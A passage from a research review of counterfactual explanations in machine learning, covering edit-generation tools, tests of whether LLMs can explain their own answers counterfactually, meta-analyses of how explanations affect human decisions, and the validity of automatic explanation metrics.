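This shows that people can still understand a model poorly after seeing feature attributions and trying a few edits of their own. But the software chose these edits because the attributions were misleading about them, so a high error rate was likely. The students also made their predictions without first learning from any Polyjuice edits. The study therefore identifies information that people lacked, but doesn't test whether giving it to them would help them predict the model's output or find a fault.

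### A dashboard for suspicious examples

Chan, Amini and El-Assady (2023), in *Which Spurious Correlations Impact Reasoning in NLI Models?*, start from examples already in the training data. Their dashboard searches for pairs of sentences that resemble other pairs but have a different label, and that were hard for the model to learn. It measures difficulty with six copies of the model saved at different stages of training. An example is hard if the copies gave its correct label a low probability, or if that probability varied a lot between them. The dashboard uses only examples on which at least 75% of annotators agreed, since a wrong label can also make an example hard.

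A user sees the suspicious example next to its closest neighbours, some with the same label and some with a different one, and tries to identify which shared feature misled the model. GPT-3 then suggests new examples of the same kind. The user corrects and labels them, and the dashboard estimates how hard each one would be for the model. Chan and colleagues call these examples "counterfactuals" because they contain the misleading feature but have another label, though they need not be small edits of existing text.

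In one example, the premise says that most people in a group have backpacks, and the hypothesis says that the group is moving towards something that *requires* a backpack. The model answered "entailment", apparently because the sentences are so similar. In another, the premise mentions a wrestler and his competitor, and the model concluded that two men were wrestling, although the premise doesn't give the competitor's sex. The dashboard also revealed obvious labelling errors.

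Chan and colleagues found these patterns by using the dashboard themselves. They also used it to write a small set of new examples. A different model, trained to be more robust, got only about 30% of these right, while guessing among the three possible answers would get 33%. This shows that the weaknesses aren't confined to one model, but not how common they are, since the dashboard is designed to help users write difficult examples.

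### Trying again until the answer changes

More recent methods use larger language models to write the edits. A simple approach is to ask for a minimal edit that would change a classifier's answer, but the first attempt often fails. *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) introduced iFlip, which runs the classifier on each edit. If the answer hasn't changed to the target, the language model gets feedback and tries again. The loop stops as soon as an edit succeeds, because further rounds sometimes undo the success.

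The table shows how often the edits changed the answer of BERT, a much older and smaller language model that served as the classifier. The first figure in each cell is for a single request, and the second is for iFlip with written feedback.

| Model writing the edits | Film reviews | News topics | Inference, premise edited | Inference, hypothesis edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 58.5%, 98.4% | 30.8%, 73.5% | 30.5%, 63.8% | 40.4%, 77.0% |
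| Qwen3 32B | 68.4%, 98.0% | 16.4%, 73.2% | 45.4%, 59.6% | 52.4%, 75.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.4%, 99.6% | 41.6%, 90.0% | 40.2%, 56.6% | 53.4%, 68.0% |

Most of the improvement seems to come from more attempts. With OLMo 2, trying again without feedback changed an average of 75% of answers across the four columns, compared with 78% for written feedback and 80% for feedback that pointed to randomly chosen words.

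A method can also succeed more often without making more informative edits. On news stories, the texts from Llama's successful method were less similar to the originals than those from its single attempts (0.53 against 0.71, where 1 means identical in meaning). If software rewrites most of a sports story to turn it into a business story, a developer can't tell which words the classifier relied on.

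Three people rated edits of ten news stories on a six-point scale. iFlip's edits averaged 5.10 for how completely they explained the decision, 5.13 for overall satisfaction and 4.83 for feasibility. The single-request method averaged 3.27, 2.93 and 3.40. The gap is large, but the sample is very small, and edits that fail to change the classifier's answer make poor explanations. The raters didn't have to predict the classifier's answers or look for faults.

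Wang and colleagues also retrained classifiers on the edits OLMo 2 had written. Accuracy on film reviews rose from 77.9% to between 87.9% and 93.1%, depending on the type of feedback. Accuracy on inference with edited premises fell slightly with every type of feedback. Unlike Wu and colleagues, they compared these classifiers with one trained only on the original examples, so the gain on film reviews may come partly from having more data.

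### Do developers find more faults?

None of these studies shows that developers found or fixed more faults with the tools than without them. Wu and colleagues demonstrated their own tool, as did Chan and colleagues. In the other experiments, the people who used or rated the edits labelled examples, made predictions or gave opinions. The retraining experiments show that altered text can improve a model, but nobody in them had to diagnose a fault first.

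A controlled comparison should let the developers without the tool write and run their own edits, as they would in practice. The analysis of negation suggests that software would help most by applying one type of edit to hundreds of sentences, which is tedious to do by hand.

### Asking for a change that works

In all these cases, the developer sees the model's real answer to the altered text, but a person who asks the model what would have changed its answer gets only the model's prediction. Such an explanation is valid if the change it names changes the answer, and minimal if no smaller change would.

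In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) tested validity in seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In one example, they asked Llama 3.1 70B for the final weight of a box. Someone adds jelly beans until the box weighs 2 pounds, then enough brownies to triple the weight, another 2 pounds of jelly beans, and enough gummy worms to double the total. The model correctly answered 16. When the researchers asked it to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25, it changed the first 2 pounds to 3. The correct answer to the revised problem is (3 × 3 + 2) × 2 = 22, but the model answered 26. A starting weight of 3.5 pounds would have made the correct answer 25.

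On school mathematics problems like this one, most of the models produced valid explanations less than 10% of the time. They did better on most other tasks, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews, though validity was often low when they predicted people's incomes from census data. The mathematics result is partly due to weak arithmetic, since the researchers asked the models to answer without writing out their working. A model that can't solve the revised problem can't reliably write one with a given answer.

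Validity on the mathematics problems rose sharply when the model could still see the earlier conversation, probably because the conversation contained the target answer and the model could repeat it without solving the problem. Checking an explanation in the same conversation can therefore make a false explanation look true.

### Too far or not far enough

Measuring minimality is harder, because it requires knowing the smallest change that would have worked. Mayne and colleagues could find that change because they used simple tasks with 1,600 to 1,936 possible inputs and recorded each model's answer to every input. The models predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000 from age and education, whether a house costs more than $1.5 million from its size and numbers of rooms and floors, and whether a patient has heart disease from four facts about the patient.

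The distance between two inputs is the average change per feature, as a share of that feature's range:

d(x, x′) = (1/p) Σ |x_k − x′_k| / range_k

where p is the number of features. Suppose a model puts a house of 3,000 square feet, with three bedrooms, two bathrooms and two floors, below $1.5 million, and the nearest change that would reverse this is an area of 5,000 square feet. Areas in the data range from 500 to 10,000, so the distance is (2,000 / 9,500) / 4, or about 0.05. The largest house in the data is 0.64 away. An explanation that named it would be valid, but it would overshoot by 0.59.

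When Mayne and colleagues asked language models for any change that would reverse the models' answer, nearly all the changes the models gave did so, but only 2.9% were the smallest that would. Asked to change a house's details so that it would cost more than $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 named the largest possible house 46% of the time, which doesn't show how small a change would have been enough.

When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models usually stopped too soon:

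| Model | Valid, any change (average) | Valid, smallest change: income | House price | Heart disease | Exactly minimal, smallest change (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 99.8% | 50.0% | 14.8% | 31.6% | 19.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 15.2% | 10.3% | 25.3% | 9.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 91.5% | 10.5% | 12.8% | 33.7% | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 87.1% | 10.3% | 21.4% | 25.5% | 11.6% |
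| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99.8% | 67.1% | 18.4% | 23.1% | 13.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 51.5% | 19.3% | 19.2% | 17.5% |
| o3 | 100% | 49.6% | 40.3% | 31.8% | 22.5% |

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates may not hold for newer ones. Mayne and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's general ability and its performance on this task, so it is hard to guess how much newer models have improved.

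The measure scores all failures the same. If the boundary is at 5,000 square feet, an answer of 4,500 gets no more credit than an answer of 3,500, although the first would give a user a much better idea of where the boundary is.

### Why the models miss

Unstable answers, which could leave a model without a clear boundary, do little to account for the models' poor explanations. Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3, and 91.4% of its invalid explanations stayed invalid under every wording. Trouble calculating distances doesn't account for the poor explanations either, at least for the reasoning models. The two DeepSeek models and o3 picked the nearest of four houses at least 98% of the time, but they were not consistently better at explaining themselves.

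The researchers then read 30 chains of reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 70B. In these, the model compared possible changes and calculated their distances correctly, but it referred to the boundary of some other model and never considered what its own answers would be. Telling it to predict its own answers raised validity on house prices only from 21.4% to 23.3%. Mayne and colleagues suggest that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting its own behaviour in a separate conversation. This explanation is reasonable, but they tested the instructions on only one model and one task.

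An invalid explanation does little harm if a developer treats it as a suggestion and tests it, as iFlip does with each edit. It can do more harm if the doctor in the opening example accepts the model's answer and tells his patient to aim for a blood pressure of 110.

### Predicting answers to altered questions

Altered questions can also test explanations that aren't counterfactual themselves. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) introduced counterfactual simulatability, which is how well an explanation lets a person predict the model's answers to related questions. For example, if a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too.

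In one case, GPT-4 said that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Muslim countries don't commonly eat pork. The explanation was sensible, but it gave a false impression of how the model would answer a related question. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is also hard to find there, but GPT-4 said that it wasn't.

For each explanation, a language model writes several altered questions. People then judge which answer, if any, the explanation implies for each question. Precision is the share of implied answers that match the model's real ones. If an explanation implies answers to six questions and the model gives five of them, its precision is 5/6. A second measure, generality, is higher when the questions with implied answers differ more from each other, because an explanation that covers only near-copies of the original question reveals little.

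In 2023, precision on yes-or-no questions was about 80% for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Explanations the models wrote before answering were not substantially better than those they wrote afterwards. People agreed only moderately about what an explanation implied, so their judgments may account for some of the mismatches.

The 80% also doesn't measure a gain over having no explanation. People may predict many of the answers from their knowledge of the subject, as SafeLimit's users did. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) has a better design for measuring that gain. It uses two phases to test whether people and language-model judges predict a model better after seeing its explanations.

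Chen and colleagues also compared precision with plausibility, by which they mean how factually correct and coherent people find an explanation, and found no correlation. Training a model to write explanations that people approve of may therefore make the explanations more convincing without making the model's answers easier to predict.

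## The size of the gain when studies are pooled

Most experiments on counterfactuals and decisions are too small to detect a modest benefit. Cau and Spano had about 48 people in each group, so a comparison of two groups had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect only if the standardised mean difference (SMD) was at least 0.57. Ibrahim and colleagues had about 93 people per group, which lowers the threshold to 0.41. If either experiment finds no effect, there may still be a small gain. Meta-analysts address this problem by pooling experiments.

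In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) pooled 33 experiments on explainable AI (XAI) from 27 articles. Participants decided, for example, whether a mushroom was edible, a hotel review was fake or a borrower would repay. Haag measured performance as the share of decisions a person got right. He estimated the average effect, assuming that the true effect varies from one experiment to another.

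| What people saw | Compared with | SMD (95% interval) | Accuracy points, if the standard deviation is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's advice with an explanation | No help | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | +5.2 (+2.8 to +7.6) |
| AI's advice with an explanation | Advice alone | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) | +0.9 (+0.1 to +1.6) |
| Feature attributions | Advice alone | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.19) | +1.1 (+0.2 to +1.9) |
| Similar examples | Advice alone | 0.07 (−0.14 to 0.27) | +0.7 (−1.4 to +2.7) |
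| Counterfactuals | Advice alone | −0.02 (−0.26 to 0.21) | −0.2 (−2.6 to +2.1) |

The gain of 0.52 over no help is a poor measure of what explanations add, because it includes the benefit of the AI's advice. Subtracting the gain of 0.09 over advice alone suggests that the advice accounts for about five-sixths of the 0.52. This estimate is rough because some experiments had only one of the two control groups, so the two averages come from different sets of experiments.

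Haag also found that the gain differed significantly between types of explanation when the control group had no help (p < 0.001). But the experiments on some types may have used a more accurate AI than the experiments on others. He rightly draws no conclusion about explanation types from this difference, and relies instead on comparisons with people who had the AI's advice but no explanation.

### How small an effect of 0.09 is

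If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an SMD of 0.09 is a gain of 0.9 points, or about one more correct decision in every 110. The average person given an explanation would do better than about 54% of the people given advice alone.

The number of people needed in each group to detect an effect of size d is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and 0.84 to an 80% chance of success. For an effect of 0.52, this gives 58 people per group. For 0.09, it gives about 1,940. Haag's comparison with advice alone covers 7,706 participants in 68 comparisons, an average of about 113 people for both groups together, so a typical experiment had almost no chance of detecting an effect this small.

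The standard deviation of 10 points is an assumption, and the actual figure depends partly on how many cases each person judges. Someone who is right 65% of the time will sometimes score higher or lower by luck. Luck alone produces a standard deviation of about 8 points over 32 cases, the number Wang and Yin used, and about 17 points over eight cases, the number used in an experiment where people guessed which city a street photograph came from. The same two-point improvement would therefore give an SMD of at most 0.24 in the longer test and at most 0.12 in the shorter one. This also helps to explain why the drink-driving gain, measured over 80 cases without AI advice in view, looks so large as an SMD.

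### The same answer from fewer studies

Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, had already reached much the same estimates from nine articles. Advice with explanations improved performance by 0.59 over no help (0.39 to 0.79) and by 0.07 over advice alone (−0.15 to 0.30). The comparison with advice alone had only 999 observations, so it could have missed a real effect of 0.09.

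Eight of the nine articles that Schemmer and colleagues analysed are also in Haag's pool, so the agreement between the two analyses is not independent confirmation. Schemmer and colleagues also distinguished advice from explanation differently from Haag. They counted a confidence score as an explanation, whereas Haag counted advice with a confidence score as advice alone.

Schemmer and colleagues also calculated a prediction interval, which estimates the range in which the true effect in a new experiment would fall. It ran from −0.59 to 0.74. If scores had a standard deviation of 10, that would be from about 6 points worse to 7 points better. This range matters more than the average to a hospital choosing a system, because its staff and task may be far from average.

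In Haag's larger pool, most experiments seem to vary less than this. About half of the variation between results was more than chance would produce, but when he removed five unusual comparisons, that share fell to 15% and the average hardly changed, at 0.10. Most experiments are therefore consistent with a small benefit from explanations, while a few had much better or worse results. Haag suspects that differences in context explain these few, but his analysis doesn't identify which differences matter.

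### Weaker studies found larger gains

Haag rated the experiments with RoB 2, a standard set of questions about flaws that could bias a randomised trial. Many articles didn't explain how the researchers had assigned people to groups, or whether the groups were alike at the start. Some researchers had excluded eligible participants after assigning them. He rated the risk of bias as low in 17 experiments and high in four, and gave 12 the middle rating, "some concerns".

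The gain over advice alone was 0.05 in the low-risk experiments (p = 0.38), 0.11 in those with some concerns (p = 0.02) and 0.28 in the high-risk ones (p < 0.01). These averages differed significantly (p = 0.02). When Haag dropped the high-risk experiments, the overall gain fell to 0.07 (interval −0.01 to 0.15) and was no longer significant (p = 0.06).

The estimate fell only from 0.09 to 0.07, so its loss of significance matters less than the result for the low-risk experiments. The interval for these better studies runs from −0.04 to 0.14, which is compatible with both no benefit and a gain of about one and a half points.

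It's less certain that the flaws caused the larger gains. Only four experiments had a high risk of bias, and they may have differed in other ways, such as having tasks that suited explanations. In the comparison with no help, the low-risk experiments had the larger gain, 0.62 against 0.37 for those with some concerns, although the difference was not significant. Haag was also lenient in rating an experiment as low-risk if its only problem was that the researchers had not published a plan in advance. Such a plan makes it harder to try several analyses and report the most favourable one.

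A test for publication bias found no sign that small experiments reported larger effects than big ones, as they would if researchers published small studies only when the results were good.

### What went into the counterfactual estimate

The average for counterfactuals is close to zero, but its interval includes the gain of 0.11 for feature attributions. The differences between explanation types were not significant (p = 0.49), so the pooled studies don't show that attributions are better. The result is strong evidence against a medium or large average benefit from counterfactuals in tasks like these, but it doesn't rule out a gain or loss of two points.

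Going by Haag's list of studies, the estimate comes from six articles, two of which tested rules instead of counterfactuals. Haag counts these rules, called anchors, in the same category because they serve a similar purpose, though he describes them as the logical opposite of counterfactuals. An anchor lists facts that are enough to keep the output the same. For the refused applicant in the first section, the anchor might be that the lender refuses anyone who earns £40,000 or less, has spent three years or less in the job and has missed a payment. She couldn't tell from this which change would get her the loan.

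The two articles are *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, in which people predicted incomes and reoffending, and the insulin experiment by Van der Waa and colleagues. In a third article, people deciding on loans saw the AI's predicted outcomes, which Haag also classes as counterfactual. They tended to follow the AI's advice, especially when it was wrong. In a fourth, about hateful tweets, the explanations were highlighted words, and the counterfactual version sometimes distressed readers. The remaining two are Wang and Yin's experiments and a study of neurological diagnoses.

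An earlier version of the meta-analysis shows how much the estimate depends on this selection. *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024) pooled 14 articles and found a non-significant gain of 0.17 for counterfactuals over advice alone (−0.04 to 0.39). Two years later, with more studies, the estimate was −0.02.

The added anchor study may partly explain the fall. The 2024 version doesn't cite *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, which had the most negative effect of any article in the comparison by Schemmer and colleagues. If that study pulled the average down, some of the fall is due to anchors rather than counterfactuals. The interval also became slightly wider, although extra data would normally narrow it, so the added experiments probably had different results from the earlier ones. A pooled estimate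 that included only true counterfactuals would be more useful, even with fewer studies.

As noted earlier, Röber and colleagues cite another experiment, a large one with software agents, as showing benefits from counterfactuals. Haag reports that what appears to be the same experiment found that feature importance improved people's performance and counterfactuals did not. Both accounts could be right, because the experiment also measured trust and how explainable people found the agent, and counterfactuals may have improved those.

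### What the pool leaves out

Haag excluded many studies so that he could compare the experiments that remained. In the final selection, the most common reason was the lack of a suitable control group, which ruled out 82 articles. He also excluded studies in which the same people tried several kinds of support, because they might have applied what they learned from one to the next. This rule would exclude the study of therapists, and the restriction to right-or-wrong decisions would exclude the house-price experiment.

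He also left out studies in which people predict what a model will do or see explanations only after finishing a task. Explanations could therefore teach people something they can use later without affecting the pooled result. He did not cover explanations for developers diagnosing a model, so the average of −0.02 is not evidence about debugging.

Of the counterfactual experiments that earlier sections described in detail, only Wang and Yin's are in the pool. Because of these exclusions, the others provide a mostly separate check on the pooled result. Some of them, such as the reoffending study by Ibrahim and colleagues, also found no overall gain over advice alone.

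Even within the pool, the tasks vary so much that averaging their results is questionable. Haag interprets his results with cognitive fit theory, the idea that people do better when information comes in a form that suits the task. On this view, a counterfactual might help someone explore what a model does but only distract someone who has to classify a tweet quickly. This is plausible, but he didn't rate how well each explanation suited its task, so the meta-analysis doesn't test it.

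### Can an automatic score replace a test with people?

Large experiments are expensive, which may be one reason only about three in ten papers on counterfactuals report any test with users. Most researchers instead compute scores, such as how far a counterfactual is from the query case or how many features it changes. These scores can replace user tests only if they reflect what people get from an explanation.

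In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) compared seven such metrics with ratings from 167 people. They generated 85 counterfactuals for models that predict whether a mushroom is edible, how obese a person is and whether a patient has heart disease. Each participant rated 12 of them on five questions, such as whether the explanation was understandable, plausible and satisfying. The researchers averaged the answers into one quality score for each counterfactual.

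Across all 85, the trust score was the only automatic score that correlated significantly with people's ratings (r = 0.307, p = 0.004). It divides a counterfactual's distance from the nearest other class by its distance from examples of the class it is supposed to belong to, so it is high when the counterfactual is well inside its new class. The trust score accounts for about 9% of the variation in ratings. The other six correlations, including those for closeness and the number of changed features, were all below 0.1 in size.

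Some of these averages are weak because stronger results cancelled out. The diversity of the changed features correlated negatively with several ratings for mushrooms and positively for obesity. For heart disease, none of the correlations was significant. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people wanted few, small changes in the mushroom explanations and more comprehensive ones for obesity.

The paper may have the direction of this correlation backwards. On its rating scale, 1 meant "definitely yes" and 4 meant "definitely no", and it doesn't mention reversing the scale. Without reversal, a negative correlation would mean that people liked larger changes better. Higher trust scores might likewise go with worse ratings. This doesn't affect the main finding that the correlations are weak.

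The study probably understates how well a good score could do. Participants agreed little with each other, and even the averaged ratings were only modestly reliable, so much of their variation was noise. If half of it was noise, a perfect score would correlate with the ratings at only about 0.7. Each subject also had 25 or 30 counterfactuals, enough to reliably detect a correlation of 0.5 but not one of 0.3.

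Liedeker and colleagues also tried to predict ratings from all 127 combinations of the scores, using five kinds of statistical model. Even the best kind was less accurate, on average, than guessing the mean rating every time. With so few counterfactuals to learn from, models with several inputs were likely to fail, so this result is weaker evidence against the scores than the correlations are.

### Closeness and what people prefer

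In a pilot study for *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, 20 online workers considered 20 refused loan applications, each with two counterfactuals, and chose the counterfactual they found more acceptable. They preferred the one closer to the original application in 63.81% of cases.

That percentage comes only from pairs where ordinary distance and a weighted distance favoured different options, so it isn't a general success rate for closeness. The weighted distance gave more weight to changes the researchers considered difficult. Pairs where both measures favoured the same option might have been easier to predict, but the pilot had none. Guessing at random would be right 50% of the time. The percentage mainly shows that the researchers' guesses about difficulty predicted people's choices worse than ordinary closeness did. One participant, for example,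 would rather have moved from a private employer to the government than borrowed less, which went against the researchers' weights.

In the main study, with 41 people, the researchers therefore calculated separate weights for each person from 25 choices made in an interview. In a second interview, participants chose between the counterfactual selected using their own weights and the one closest by the ordinary measure. They chose the personalised one 80.2% of the time. People thus preferred the closest counterfactual in about 64% of choices when the alternative was based on the researchers' weights, but in only about 20% when it was based on their own.

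People also had limits that an average distance would not capture. One person refused to consider any change that required a credit score above 780, because reaching it would take years of on-time payments. The researchers combined such limits with the personal weights and correctly predicted 27 of 32 choices, but they had developed the method from the same study and still need to test it on new people. Scoring explanations this way is also no longer fully automatic, because the software has to question each person first.

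Both studies measured opinions and preferences, which predicted performance poorly in the drink-driving and internship experiments. A score that predicted ratings perfectly could still be high for explanations that don't help people decide.

Automatic checks remain useful for questions that don't depend on a user, such as whether a counterfactual changes the output or contains an impossible value. To find out whether a higher score leads to better decisions, researchers would have to give two groups the same advice, one with high-scoring counterfactuals and the other with low-scoring ones, and compare their accuracy. If the difference were as small as the average gain from explanations in Haag's pool, each group would need about 1,940 people to detect it.
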